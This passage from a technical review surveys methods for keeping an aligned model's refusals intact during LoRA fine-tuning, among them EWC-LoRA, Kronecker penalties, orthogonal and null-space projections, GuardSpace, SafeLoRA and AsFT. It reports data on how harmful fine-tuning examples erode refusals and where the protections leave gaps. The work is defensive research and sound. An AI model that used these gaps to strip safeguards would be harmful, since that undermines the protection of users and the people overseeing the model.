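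A simplified refusal shows how the scale can differ so much. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, and let z be the log-odds of refusing. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.01 for the refusal and −0.99 for compliance. With the refusal as the correct label, the empirical Fisher is 0.01² = 0.0001. The exact Fisher is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099,

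which is 99 times larger. The empirical version nearly vanishes on behavior that a model has learned well, and an aligned model's refusals are usually of that kind.

The exact version is impractical for most language models because it needs a gradient for every possible next token, and their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. A team can instead sample an answer to each prompt from the reference model and square the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the example above, 99% of the exact value comes from the 1% of answers in which the model complies, and a small sample may contain none of them.

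### Three ways to penalize a LoRA update

Zheng and colleagues compare three ways of applying EWC to LoRA:

- Separate Fishers: measure the importance of each entry of B and of each entry of A, and penalize the movement of both matrices. Wei and colleagues had done this in 2025.
- A fixed Fisher: measure the importance of each full-size weight once, before fine-tuning, and use it to penalize the product BA. Xiang and colleagues had used a precomputed Fisher like this in 2023.
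- A product Fisher: penalize BA in the same way, but measure importance again after each task and add it to a running total.

The fixed and product versions share one formula, (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ (BA)ᵢⱼ². Separate Fishers give a different penalty, and the smallest possible adapter shows the problem with it. Let a and b be single numbers with a = 2 and b = 0.5, so their product is 1, and let the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the product be 1. By the chain rule, the gradient is b = 0.5 for a and a = 2 for b. Squaring gives F_a = 0.25 and F_b = 4, while the Fisher of the product is 1. The table shows the penalty for two moves with λ = 1.

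| Move to | Change in product | Separate penalties | Penalty on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0.25 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| a = 2.4, b = 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.040 | 0.097 |

The model computes only with the product, so the move to a = 4 is harmless. But the separate penalties are 15 times larger for that move than for the one that changes the product by 44%.

The penalty in the second row is too small mainly because separate penalties don't account for a and b changing together. Raising a by 0.4 adds about 0.2 to the product, and raising b by 0.1 adds another 0.2. Squaring the total gives ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, but squaring the parts first gives ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for matrices, using separate Fishers drops the cross term between the two factors, so the penalty differs from the one on ΔW except in special cases. The remaining gap between 0.08 and 0.097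 comes from the product of the two changes, 0.4 × 0.1, which any penalty based on gradients at the starting point leaves out.

Higher-rank adapters have much more of this redundancy. For any invertible r by r matrix M, replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA leaves BA unchanged. At rank 16, B and A can therefore move in 256 independent directions without affecting the model.

Using separate Fishers for A and B has a worse defect when the adapter is new and the model is already aligned. B starts at zero, and the gradient for A is Bᵀ times the gradient for the full matrix, so A's gradient and Fisher are also zero at that point. The penalty therefore doesn't limit how much A can grow. Training could make A ten times larger and B ten times smaller, which would cut the penalty on B by a factor of 100 without changing the update to the model. A penalty on the product BA would stay the same under this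 rescaling.

### EWC-LoRA

EWC-LoRA, the method Zheng and colleagues propose, applies the product Fisher to a sequence of tasks. It keeps one running table of importances, with an entry for every weight in the adapted matrices. In the standard setup the table starts at zero. Each task then goes through five steps:

1. Set B to zero and A to random values.
2. Train B and A on the task's loss plus the penalty on BA, weighted by the running table.
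3. Compute the gradient for each full-size weight on the task's data, square it and average over examples.
4. Multiply the running table by 0.9 and add the new averages.
5. Merge BA into the frozen weights, then delete the task's data and its separate averages.

After each merge, BA is the difference from the most recently merged weights. The penalty's gradient for B is λ(F ∘ BA)Aᵀ, where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The penalty covers 16.8 million weight entries, but its gradients apply only to the 131,072 trainable parameters.

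Because the importance table starts at zero, training on the first task carries no penalty. EWC-LoRA in this form therefore protects the tasks in the sequence but not the model's earlier behavior, including an aligned model's refusals. To protect those, a team would have to fill the table with importances measured on refusals before the first task.

The main ablation uses a vision transformer (an image model built like a language model) and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs whose 100 classes are divided into ten tasks. Accuracy is averaged over all ten tasks at the end of training.

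| Fisher | Accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 82.99% | 87.56% | 98.86% | 0 GB |
| Fixed | 83.87% | 93.15% | 94.74% | 1 GB |
| Separate, for B and A | 86.41% | 94.23% | 96.47% | 4 GB |
| Product (EWC-LoRA) | 87.91% | 94.45% | 97.99% | 6 GB |

The product Fisher scores 1.5 points higher than separate Fishers. Most of its advantage is in plasticity, as expected if separate penalties also discourage harmless changes. Training on all ten tasks at once reached 92.82%, so EWC-LoRA closed about half the gap between plain LoRA and joint training.

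The fixed Fisher's low score matters because someone protecting a reference model would naturally use a fixed Fisher. Zheng and colleagues attribute the score to noise from directions that belong to the frozen weights. But their appendix shows that the gradients for W and ΔW are identical, since W₀ is constant. A fixed and a product Fisher measured at the same weights on the same data would therefore be identical. The two in the ablation differed in when they were measured and on what data. Zheng and colleagues computed the fixed table in advance on all ten tasks, so from the start it restricted weights that the model needed for tasks it had not yet learned. A table with the same importance for every weight did nearly as well, at 83.02%. The ablation is therefore not evidence against a fixed Fisher measured on old behavior.

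Across four image benchmarks, EWC-LoRA's final accuracy averaged 8.92 points higher than plain LoRA's and was the highest of the methods compared on three. On the fourth, ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings such as drawings and sculptures, it scored 72.86%, against 78.72% for the best competitor. Its plasticity there was 93.2%, compared with 99.6% for plain LoRA. On CIFAR-100, raising the rank from 1 to 16 increased EWC-LoRA's accuracy only from 86.77% to 88.31%.

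In their language experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained on four text-classification datasets in three different orders. They compared EWC-LoRA with O-LoRA, which keeps each task's update orthogonal to earlier ones, and TreeLoRA, which groups tasks by the similarity of their gradients. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.39% and O-LoRA 75.01%, although O-LoRA was ahead by 0.1 points in one order. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.08%, TreeLoRA 60.30% and O-LoRA 60.01%. The comparison doesn't include a plain LoRA run. It also covers only the four new tasks, so we don't know whether the Llama model could still follow instructions or refuse requests.

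They tried values of λ from 10 to 10¹⁰. Small values favored learning, large ones favored retention, and 10⁷ gave a good balance on every image benchmark. The CIFAR-100 tasks are all the same size, so the ratio in the Bayesian derivation would be 1, far below 10⁷. λ is therefore better understood as a way to adjust the balance between learning and retention than as a value the theory supplies. Using the exact Fisher on 500 images raised accuracy slightly, to 88.28%, with a best λ of 10⁵, but training took about 14 minutes per task instead of 11.

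Zheng and colleagues identify two limits of EWC-LoRA. First, the Fisher estimate becomes stale because the method measures the importance of each weight only once per task, while the weights keep drifting. When they recomputed the importances later, the ranking of the weights had changed little, but the importance values had shifted. Recomputing on old examples helps but requires storing those examples. Second, EWC-LoRA is sensitive to how hard the data are, as on ImageNet-R, so Zheng and colleagues advise choosing the rank carefully for each task.

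### Memory at language-model scale

Zheng and colleagues call the extra memory modest, at 24 GB during training instead of 18 GB. Their vision transformer has only about 86 million weights, so a 32-bit importance table for all of them would take about 0.35 GB. Most of the extra 6 GB must therefore be working memory, and the figure is little help in predicting how much extra memory a language model would need.

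For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the table of importances has 16,777,216 entries, 128 times as many as a rank-16 adapter. A model such as Llama-2-7B has four attention matrices of this size in each of its 32 layers. In 32-bit precision, the importances for these matrices take about 8.6 GB, while the adapter takes 67 MB. Adapting all linear layers, as Dettmers and colleagues recommend, increases the table to about 26 GB. That is about twice the size of the model in 16-bit precision and more than seven times its size in 4-bit precision. Merging after each task is also harder with a 4-bit model.

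Memory use does stay constant as tasks are added, as claimed, but the table takes 8.6 GB, enough to hold 128 separate task adapters if they cover only the attention matrices. Someone who fine-tunes an aligned model once or twice therefore saves no memory. Storing the table in 16 bits would halve its size. A program could also keep it in ordinary memory and copy in one layer at a time, which is slower.

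Computing time is less of a problem, because forming BA for one matrix takes about as many multiplications as passing 16 tokens through the original matrix, and a training batch usually contains thousands of tokens.

### Kronecker-factored penalties

Chen and Garner penalized the LoRA product two years before EWC-LoRA, using a fixed Fisher. They fine-tuned Meta's OPT language models with rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices. They estimated the Fisher on 20,000 passages sampled from the Pile, a public text collection that supplied part of OPT's training data, and measured forgetting as the rise in perplexity on 2,000 other passages.

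They also tested a penalty that keeps some of the interactions between weights. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, had introduced it for forgetting and kept accuracy above 90% across 50 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. For a layer with input h, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's result. The gradient for the weight matrix is then ghᵀ, and the squared effect of an update ΔW is (gᵀΔWh)². If g and h are independent, the average over old inputs depends only on two matrices, G = the average of ggᵀ and S = the average of hhᵀ. The penalty becomes

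(λ/2) tr(G ΔW S ΔWᵀ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The Fisher matrix of the layer is the Kronecker product of S and G, which gives the method its name.

This table shows their results after fine-tuning on MNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | OPT-350M accuracy | OPT-350M perplexity | OPT-1.3B accuracy | OPT-1.3B perplexity |
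|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 15.40 | – | 11.18 |
| Plain LoRA | 83.33% | 523.7 | 87.70% | 23.55 |
| Equal pull on every weight | 83.35% | 33.65 | 87.77% | 15.66 |
| EWC (diagonal) | 83.67% | 18.67 | 87.78% | 11.72 |
| Kronecker-factored | 84.21% | 17.24 | 87.76% | 11.45 |

These gains cannot come from weaker learning, since accuracy on the new task is as high as with plain LoRA or higher. But the value of 523.7 is an extreme case. Chen and Garner trained a separate classifier on top of the model, so the MNLI loss did not depend on the model's ability to produce text. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M on a large set of Wikipedia articles instead, perplexity on the Pile rose to 31.74 with plain LoRA, 16.87 with EWC and 16.08 with the Kronecker version. Both penalties made the model slightly worse at predicting the new articles.

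The diagonal Fisher needed few examples. Estimating it from 20 passages instead of 20,000 left perplexity after MNLI almost unchanged, at 18.63. The Kronecker version was still ahead of EWC with 200 passages, but its perplexity rose to 21.39 with 20.

The Kronecker version showed its clearest advantage in a speech model adapted to one speaker. Chen and Garner scored how closely the model could still imitate nine other speakers. The score was 0.293 before fine-tuning, 0.203 after plain LoRA, 0.224 with EWC and 0.280 with the Kronecker version. The Kronecker version also matched the new speaker slightly better than EWC did.

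The formula suggests why. ΔWh is the change the update makes to the layer's activations on an old input. The Kronecker penalty grows with the size of that change and gives more weight to directions to which the loss is sensitive. A diagonal penalty cannot represent such directions unless they line up with single weights. The Kronecker penalty is therefore close to a constraint on activations, measured on old inputs, even though it is written as a penalty on weights.

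Low rank makes this penalty quick to compute. With ΔW = BA it equals (λ/2) tr((BᵀGB)(ASAᵀ)), and both factors are only r by r. Low rank does not save memory, because G and S must still be stored. For a square matrix they have twice as many entries as the diagonal table, and together they take about 17 GB for the attention matrices of a 7B model. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reduces the Fisher to a single direction g, with the penalty (λ/2)(gᵀΔθ)². This takes no more storage than the diagonal and still lets opposite changes cancel. However, the method relies on a property of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, so the paper is not evidence about language models.

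### Data that represent the old behavior

EWC measures a weight's importance by averaging its squared gradient over a set of inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what EWC protects. Text like the Pile rarely contains a harmful request followed by a refusal. Suppose one passage in 1,000 does, and a weight has a squared gradient of 1 on those passages and 0 on all others. Its importance is then 0.001, so EWC barely penalizes changes to it. If those changes damaged the model's refusals, perplexity on the Pile would hardly change.

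EWC can partly do without the original safety data. The Fisher uses the model's own outputs, so a team needs only protected prompts, and the reference model supplies the answers. The diagonal Fisher worked with 20 passages, which suggests that a few hundred prompts might be enough. However, that result is for general text, and the sampling noise described above is a bigger problem for refusals. Importances measured on blunt harmful requests may also miss weights that matter only when the request is disguised.

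Even with perfect coverage, the quadratic approximation can underpenalize the loss of a confident refusal. In the earlier example, the model refuses with probability 0.99, the log-odds z are about 4.6, and the exact Fisher is 0.0099. If fine-tuning lowers z to 0, the model refuses only half the time. The quadratic formula gives a penalty of ½ × 0.0099 × 4.6² ≈ 0.10, while the true KL divergence is 0.64. The refusal is so certain near the old weights that small changes barely affect it, and the formula misses the steeper slope farther away. This may be one reason why EWC protected refusals only weakly in a direct comparison on one LoRA adapter, covered in a later section.

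EWC also needs the new task and the old behavior to depend on partly different weights. Otherwise it can protect the old behavior only by blocking learning of the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing the Fisher matrices of two digit-recognition tasks. Nearly identical tasks relied on the same weights throughout the network. Tasks with very different images relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, because they used the same labels. Math answers and refusals are both written in English sentences, so they probably share some weights too. A team can measure the overlap before training by comparing a Fisher matrix computed on protected prompts with one computed on the new task's data.

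### AlignGuard-LoRA

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) apply the Fisher matrix directly to safety in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, computes the eigenvectors of each layer's Fisher matrix, ranks these directions by how sensitive the loss is to them, and keeps enough of the top ones to cover 80% of the total sensitivity. It then splits the update into P·BA, which they call alignment-critical, and (I − P)BA, which they treat as task-specific, where P is the projection onto the kept directions. A Fisher-weighted penalty restrains the alignment-critical part, a second penalty stabilizes the task-specific part, and two further terms discourage overlap between them.

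After fine-tuning on summarization, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 91.3% to 71.4% with plain LoRA and was 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. AlignGuard-LoRA's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, were less than 0.4 points below plain LoRA's. The harmless test prompts are mostly general-knowledge questions, so they would reveal little over-refusal.

Inconsistencies in the paper make these results hard to rely on. Das and colleagues describe the refusal figures as a 50% reduction in drift, but plain LoRA lost 19.9 points and AlignGuard-LoRA lost none. They also report that removing one of the overlap terms increased drift by 11.4%, although that term cannot affect training. It is the squared cosine of the angle between the two parts of the update, which is always zero because the parts are orthogonal by construction, as the appendix confirms.

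The paper is also inconsistent about which data go into the Fisher matrix. The main text uses the loss on the new task, so the strongest directions are those the new task is most sensitive to, and restraining them would not specifically protect refusals. An appendix instead describes gradients on alignment-sensitive tokens, which would fit the name "alignment-critical" but requires the safety data that the method supposedly doesn't need.

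Das and colleagues moved the model along one Fisher direction at a time, measured how much its refusal rate changed, and reported that the strongest directions had the largest effect. This check is still worth repeating before any fine-tuning, with the team's own Fisher matrix and protected prompts. If moving along the strongest directions leaves refusals intact but moving along weak ones breaks them, the penalty would restrain the wrong part of the update.

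## Restricting the direction of updates: orthogonal and null-space methods

A weight penalty discourages damaging changes but doesn't rule them out. Projection removes the part of the update ΔW that lies in certain directions, without limiting the size of the rest. Methods differ mainly in where they get these directions. Some use the weights of earlier adapters or of the frozen model, which requires no old data. Others use the activations that protected prompts produce.

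### Orthogonality to earlier adapters

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced O-LoRA, which trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones and adds a loss term for overlap between them. In ΔW = BA, the rows of A are the input directions the adapter reads, and the columns of B are the output directions it writes to. Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, describe the loss term for the reading side. For adapter number t, in the BA notation, it is

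λ Σᵢ ‖AᵢAₜᵀ‖², summed over the earlier adapters i < t,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The term is zero when the new adapter reads only directions orthogonal to those the earlier ones read. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) states the constraint for the writing side instead, as BᵢᵀBₜ = 0.

Neither version uses the old task's inputs, so orthogonality can't guarantee that the layer's outputs on the old task stay the same. Suppose the old adapter uses only the first coordinate of the activation and the new one uses only the second. The loss term is zero, but if an old-task activation is (1, 1), the new adapter still acts on its second coordinate and changes the layer's output.

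O-LoRA can still reduce forgetting substantially. Liang and Li trained T5-large on 15 language tasks in two different orders. Average forgetting was 41.9 and 36.6 points when each task simply got a new adapter, and 19.2 and 12.0 points with O-LoRA. With Llama-2-7B, forgetting with O-LoRA was 15.8 and 20.2 points. Liang and Li reduced it to 5.0 and 5.6 points by adding a gate, a small network that uses the input text to scale the newest adapter toward zero on old tasks. To protect refusals, the gate would have to recognize harmful requests as old-task inputs even when users disguise them.

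Other evidence suggests that O-LoRA sometimes makes no difference. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained a vision transformer on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in sequence, with five random seeds. Forgetting was 13.5% with plain LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA, a difference well within chance (p = 0.73). The smallest angle between the subspaces spanned by different tasks' gradients averaged about 60 degrees with either method. Steele concludes that the tasks were already nearly orthogonal, and that methods like O-LoRA should help mainly when tasks are similar and their subspaces lie at small angles.

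However, 60 degrees is still 30 degrees short of orthogonal, and O-LoRA hardly changed the angle. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a loss term that had little effect than about orthogonality itself. EWC-LoRA reduced forgetting to 9.0% in the same setting, so there was still forgetting to prevent.

Steele also fits a formula in which forgetting grows with the angle θ, as α sin²θ + β, with α = 1.93 on synthetic tasks. The formula predicts the most forgetting for orthogonal tasks, which Steele explains by suggesting that more diverse tasks also happen to be easier to forget. But the derivation has a gap, because it bounds forgetting by a term in cos θ, which is zero at right angles, and then replaces that term with sin²θ, which is largest there. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, larger angles went with less forgetting (r = −0.51), although a layer-by-layer analysis gave a positive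 correlation. The formula is therefore a weak basis for choosing a method, though the angle is still worth measuring.

In *DevFD*, a method for detecting faked faces, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that orthogonal adapters still allow forgetting early in training. O-LoRA enforces orthogonality only through a loss term, so the new adapter overlaps with the old ones until the optimizer has driven that term to zero. Meanwhile, gradients from the new task can disturb directions the old tasks use. DevFD adds a second loss term that pushes the estimated gradient directions away from the old adapters.

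This concern applies only to runs that stop early or in which the loss term never reaches zero. The old adapters are frozen, so once training ends, only the final product BₜAₜ affects the old tasks. If Aₜ ends up orthogonal to the earlier adapters, any overlap during training has no lasting effect.

A more basic problem with using O-LoRA on an aligned chat model is that the model's refusal behavior is usually in the merged weights, so there is no earlier adapter for the new one to be orthogonal to.

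### Avoiding the model's main directions

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, use the frozen weights themselves. They assume that a matrix's strongest singular directions carry its essential knowledge, and they keep the update out of them. Let U and V hold the k strongest output and input directions of W₀ as columns. The update becomes

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ) BA (I − VVᵀ).

For a protected input direction v, the right-hand factor gives (I − VVᵀ)v = 0, so ΔWv = 0 and the new matrix maps v to the same output as W₀. The left-hand factor likewise removes any change along the protected output directions. Each of the k rank-1 pieces σuvᵀ therefore stays unchanged. Projecting on the output side alone would not be enough, because the update could still change the output for v along unprotected directions.

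The proof does not rule out that training adds a new direction stronger than all the protected ones, so the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting could still appear.

Xiong and Xie trained adapters on commonsense questions, math and code, and tested each model on three benchmarks outside its training domain. The table gives the average of those three scores, with k = 128 for OPLoRA.

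| Model and training data | Plain LoRA | OPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, commonsense | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, math | 49.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 60.3% | 60.7% |

OPLoRA is ahead in all six rows, but by less than a point in five of them. The 2-point gain for Llama on math comes almost entirely from the easier ARC questions, where OPLoRA scored 67.3% and plain LoRA 62.2%. MiLoRA, which changes only the adapter's initialization, reached 67.1% on those questions. OPLoRA also scored higher on GSM8K, 49.4% against 44.9% for plain LoRA, so its gain did not come from learning less. The tables omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much there was to protect. Training with OPLoRA took 19% longer, and none of the tests measured refusals.

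Results from a second method, CLoRA, cast doubt on whether the strongest directions are special. *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLoRA, which adds a loss term that pushes A and B to be orthogonal to k fixed directions, chosen at random by default. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions and compared its average score on two broad tests of other skills before and after. The average was 26.7% before training, 20.6% after plain LoRA and 29.6% after CLoRA with 2,048 random directions. It was 29.5% after CLoRA with the strongest singular directions and 30.7% with the weakest.

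With only 128 directions, random ones did worse, at 21.5%, but the strongest and weakest singular directions were again about equal, at 25.4% and 25.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restricting the update at all. The restriction can also hinder learning. Commonsense accuracy kept rising up to 2,048 directions, but in the math runs GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.6% to 63.5% when k rose from 128 to 256.

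### Leaving protected activations unchanged

Projection can offer a stronger guarantee if it uses activations. The method runs the reference model on the protected prompts and collects the activation h that enters a layer at every token. These vectors form the columns of a matrix H. The method then seeks an update with ΔWH = 0, so that the layer's output on every collected activation stays the same.

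The directions to avoid come from the covariance matrix

C = HHᵀ = the sum of hhᵀ over all collected activations.

(Strictly, a covariance matrix would first subtract the mean.) For any direction q of length 1,

qᵀCq = the sum of (qᵀh)² over all collected activations.

This sum is zero only if q is orthogonal to every one of them. The eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero therefore span exactly the directions that the protected prompts never use, which form the null space of C. With those eigenvectors as the columns of Q, the matrix P = QQᵀ projects onto the null space, and Ph = 0 for every protected h. Now let the layer compute

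y = W₀h + BAPh.

On protected activations the last term is zero, whatever values training gives B and A.

The activation data are used to build a constraint on the weights, ΔW = ΔWP. Training doesn't require running any protected prompts, because the constraint can be computed from C alone. After training, the team can store AP in place of A, so the adapter is no larger than an ordinary one. The total squared change on the protected activations is ‖ΔWH‖² = tr(ΔWCΔWᵀ). Up to scale, this is the Kronecker-factored penalty from the previous section with G replaced by the identity, and the projection corresponds to making that penalty infinitely strong.

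If every adapted layer meets the constraint, the whole model behaves as before on the protected prompts. The first adapted layer produces its old output, so the next layer receives its old input, and the same holds for each later layer. But this covers only tokens whose activations are in H. The model produces further activations as it writes a refusal, so H should include activations from the reference model's answers as well as from the prompts.

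A two-dimensional example shows how much the constraint allows. Let the only protected activation be h = (1, 0). Then C = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the null space is the second coordinate, and P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The update

ΔW = [[0, 5], [0, 5]]

satisfies the constraint. Its first column is zero, so ΔWh = (0, 0). Now take an unseen prompt with activation h′ = (0.8, 0.6), which has the same length as h and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it. The update shifts the layer's output by 0.6 × (5, 5) = (3, 3), a change more than four times as long as the activation itself.

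The example supports Benjamin and colleagues' concern that distance between weights is a poor measure of behavioral change. The update [[0.1, 0], [0, 0]] is about 70 times smaller but does change the output on h. Lu and colleagues found the same mismatch in trained models. They measured the size of an update by its largest singular value and its effect by the average ratio of ‖ΔWh‖ to ‖h‖ on 100 test texts. LoRA with an equal pull on all adapter weights had a size of 2.07 and an effect of 0.29. CLoRA with 2,048 directions had a larger size, 5.00, but about half the effect, 0.14.

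The example also shows that protection depends on which prompts were sampled. The model's trained-in response to an unusually worded harmful request is protected only to the extent that the request's activations lie in directions covered by those of the sampled prompts. The constraint does not limit how updates act in the remaining directions.

With wider sampling, C usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero. For example, 520 prompts of 20 tokens each give 10,400 activations in a space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions. A program therefore has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Liang and Li describe a common rule, which protects the fewest directions that together account for a chosen share of the activations' squared length. If that share is 99%, the unprotected part of a typical activation still has about a tenth of the activation's length, and a large update can act on it.

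### Null-space methods in practice

*InfLoRA* (2024) applies this idea to a sequence of tasks. Before training, it makes the rows of A orthogonal to the gradients of the old tasks, then freezes A and trains only B. A layer's weight gradient has the form ghᵀ, so the old gradients lie in the span of the old inputs h. Because A's rows are orthogonal to these gradients, Ah = 0, and therefore BAh = 0, from the first training step. This avoids the early overlap that DevFD criticizes in O-LoRA.

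In Liang and Li's experiments, Llama-2-7B trained with InfLoRA lost 11.2 and 15.0 points to forgetting in the two task orders, about 5 fewer than with O-LoRA each time. These losses are still considerable, so the constraint gave far from complete protection in practice. InfLoRA can also need a lot of memory, and Steele could not run it for that reason.

To preserve refusals, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built GuardSpace (*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*), which computes P from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. It also starts the adapter from the components of W₀ that matter least on those prompts, instead of from zero. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 900 GSM8K problems and 100 harmful examples. A classifier flagged 2.4% of the model's answers to new malicious prompts as unsafe before fine-tuning, 56.0% after plain LoRA and 3.6% after GuardSpace. Math accuracy was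 23.8% with plain LoRA and 28.0% with GuardSpace. Part of that gain may come from rank, since GuardSpace used rank 128 and the LoRA baseline used rank 8.

The projector provided nearly all of the protection. With the projector and an ordinary starting point, 5.2% of answers were unsafe, compared with 52.0% with the special starting point and no projector.

Protecting more prompts reduced the share of unsafe answers, as the two-dimensional example would suggest. The share was 24.8% with 120 prompts and leveled off at between 4% and 6% with more than 220. The source of the prompts made little difference. A few hundred prompts therefore covered the directions that this test used, but the test consisted of ordinary malicious requests, so it is weak evidence about elaborate jailbreaks.

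GuardSpace did not always preserve performance. Gemma-2-9B-IT's GSM8K score fell from 77.2% before fine-tuning to 70.2% after it, although plain LoRA did no better, at 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues do not report an over-refusal rate. To guard against over-refusal, a team could add to H some harmless prompts that look sensitive, but this would leave fewer directions free for updates.

SaLoRA looks similar but guarantees something weaker. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and collect each layer's outputs W₀h rather than its inputs. They take the main directions of those outputs as the columns of U and set

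ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA.

The adapter's contribution is then orthogonal to the main directions of the old outputs, but it can be nonzero. If W₀ is the identity and the protected activation is (1, 0), SaLoRA may change the output from (1, 0) to (1, 5). This leaves the first coordinate unchanged but gives later layers a very different vector.

Li and colleagues protected those output directions because of an experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained linear classifiers on the model's activations to separate harmful from benign exchanges, and after LoRA fine-tuning the same classifiers lost more than 10 points of accuracy in every layer. After SaLoRA, a later layer that takes input only from the protected directions would still receive the old signal. Li and colleagues report that SaLoRA preserved safety better than other adapter methods. But Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce good results in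 their own setup, where SaLoRA did worse than every other method they tried, and they left it out of their comparison.

### Keeping updates along the alignment direction

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use no prompts at all. For each layer, SafeLoRA computes an alignment matrix V = W_aligned − W_base, the difference between a chat model and the base model it came from. From this it forms

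M = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

Multiplying an update by M keeps more of it in the output directions that alignment changed strongly and less in the others. After ordinary fine-tuning, SafeLoRA compares ΔW with MΔW for each layer. It replaces ΔW with MΔW only in layers where their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ, so a higher threshold alters more layers. Li and colleagues object that the results depend on settings such as τ and that the method needs the base model, which developers do not always release.

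Another weakness of relying on directions is that SafeLoRA's test ignores an update's sign. An update of −V would turn the aligned model back into the base model, but it occupies the same directions as V and has the same similarity score, so the test would treat it exactly like an update that strengthens alignment.

*AsFT* (2025) uses the same difference V during training. It adds a loss term that penalizes the part of the update outside the alignment direction, on the theory that safe models occupy a narrow basin around that direction. *CSULoRA* (2026) returns to editing finished adapters, but it shrinks the parts that fit alignment poorly instead of removing them.

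Zhang and colleagues compared plain LoRA, AsFT and GuardSpace on Llama-2-7B-Chat while increasing the share of harmful examples in the GSM8K training data. Each cell lists unsafe answers, then math accuracy.

| Harmful training examples | Plain LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% / 24.6% | 2.4% / 23.2% | 2.8% / 26.0% |
| 10% | 56.0% / 23.8% | 14.4% / 26.0% | 3.6% / 28.0% |
| 20% | 60.0% / 24.6% | 20.8% / 24.8% | 2.4% / 24.4% |

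AsFT and GuardSpace protected the model about equally well when the fine-tuning data was clean. When the data includes harmful examples, the training loss rewards compliance with harmful requests. AsFT's penalty failed to prevent the resulting loss of safety, but GuardSpace's projector still protected the model.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

AsFT keeps updates inside the directions that alignment changed. OPLoRA's reasoning would suggest the opposite, that updates should avoid any directions the old behavior depends on. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested both options on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* and found that neither separated safety from usefulness.

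Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of W_aligned − W_base, and also those of an update from training the base model only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on math problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each finished update that lay in those directions. The strongest directions held no larger a share of the update than random ones, but updates restricted to them had more effect than updates restricted to random directions, for both math and harm. The researchers conclude that models are generally sensitive in these directions, which have no special link to safety.

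Next they trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data and removed the alignment directions from the finished update. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing these directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. In two further tests, updates from harmful training and from safety training never overlapped more than other pairs of updates did, and harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping regions. On this evidence, a projection cannot filter out harm without losing a comparable amount of usefulness.

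The objection applies most directly to SafeLoRA and CSULoRA, which edit a finished update using the same weight difference. It is weaker against AsFT, which acts during training, so the optimizer can search for another way to learn the task. In the table, AsFT cut unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4% with no loss of math accuracy. But the comparison doesn't include a run of AsFT with a random direction in place of V. Since random directions worked well for CLoRA, AsFT's gain may come from restricting updates in general rather than from using V.

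Null-space methods hold a layer's output fixed on given inputs, so they can preserve safety behavior even if it shares directions with other tasks. If harmful prompts and math problems share many directions, the adapter learns less math, because the projector also removes those directions from its input on math problems. In GuardSpace, math accuracy was only slightly lower with the projector (28.0%) than without it (28.6%). But this was one task on an old model that never solved much more than a quarter of the problems, and accuracy could fall further on a task that requires more learning.

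Before training, a team can estimate how much the projection will limit new-task learning by passing new-task activations through P and measuring how much of their squared length remains. In the two-dimensional example, a math activation of (0.8, 0.6) would keep only 0.6² = 36%. If very little remains, the team can protect fewer directions or use methods that constrain activations during training, including one in the next section that couples activations with weights.

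## Holding activations fixed: features, directions and their limits

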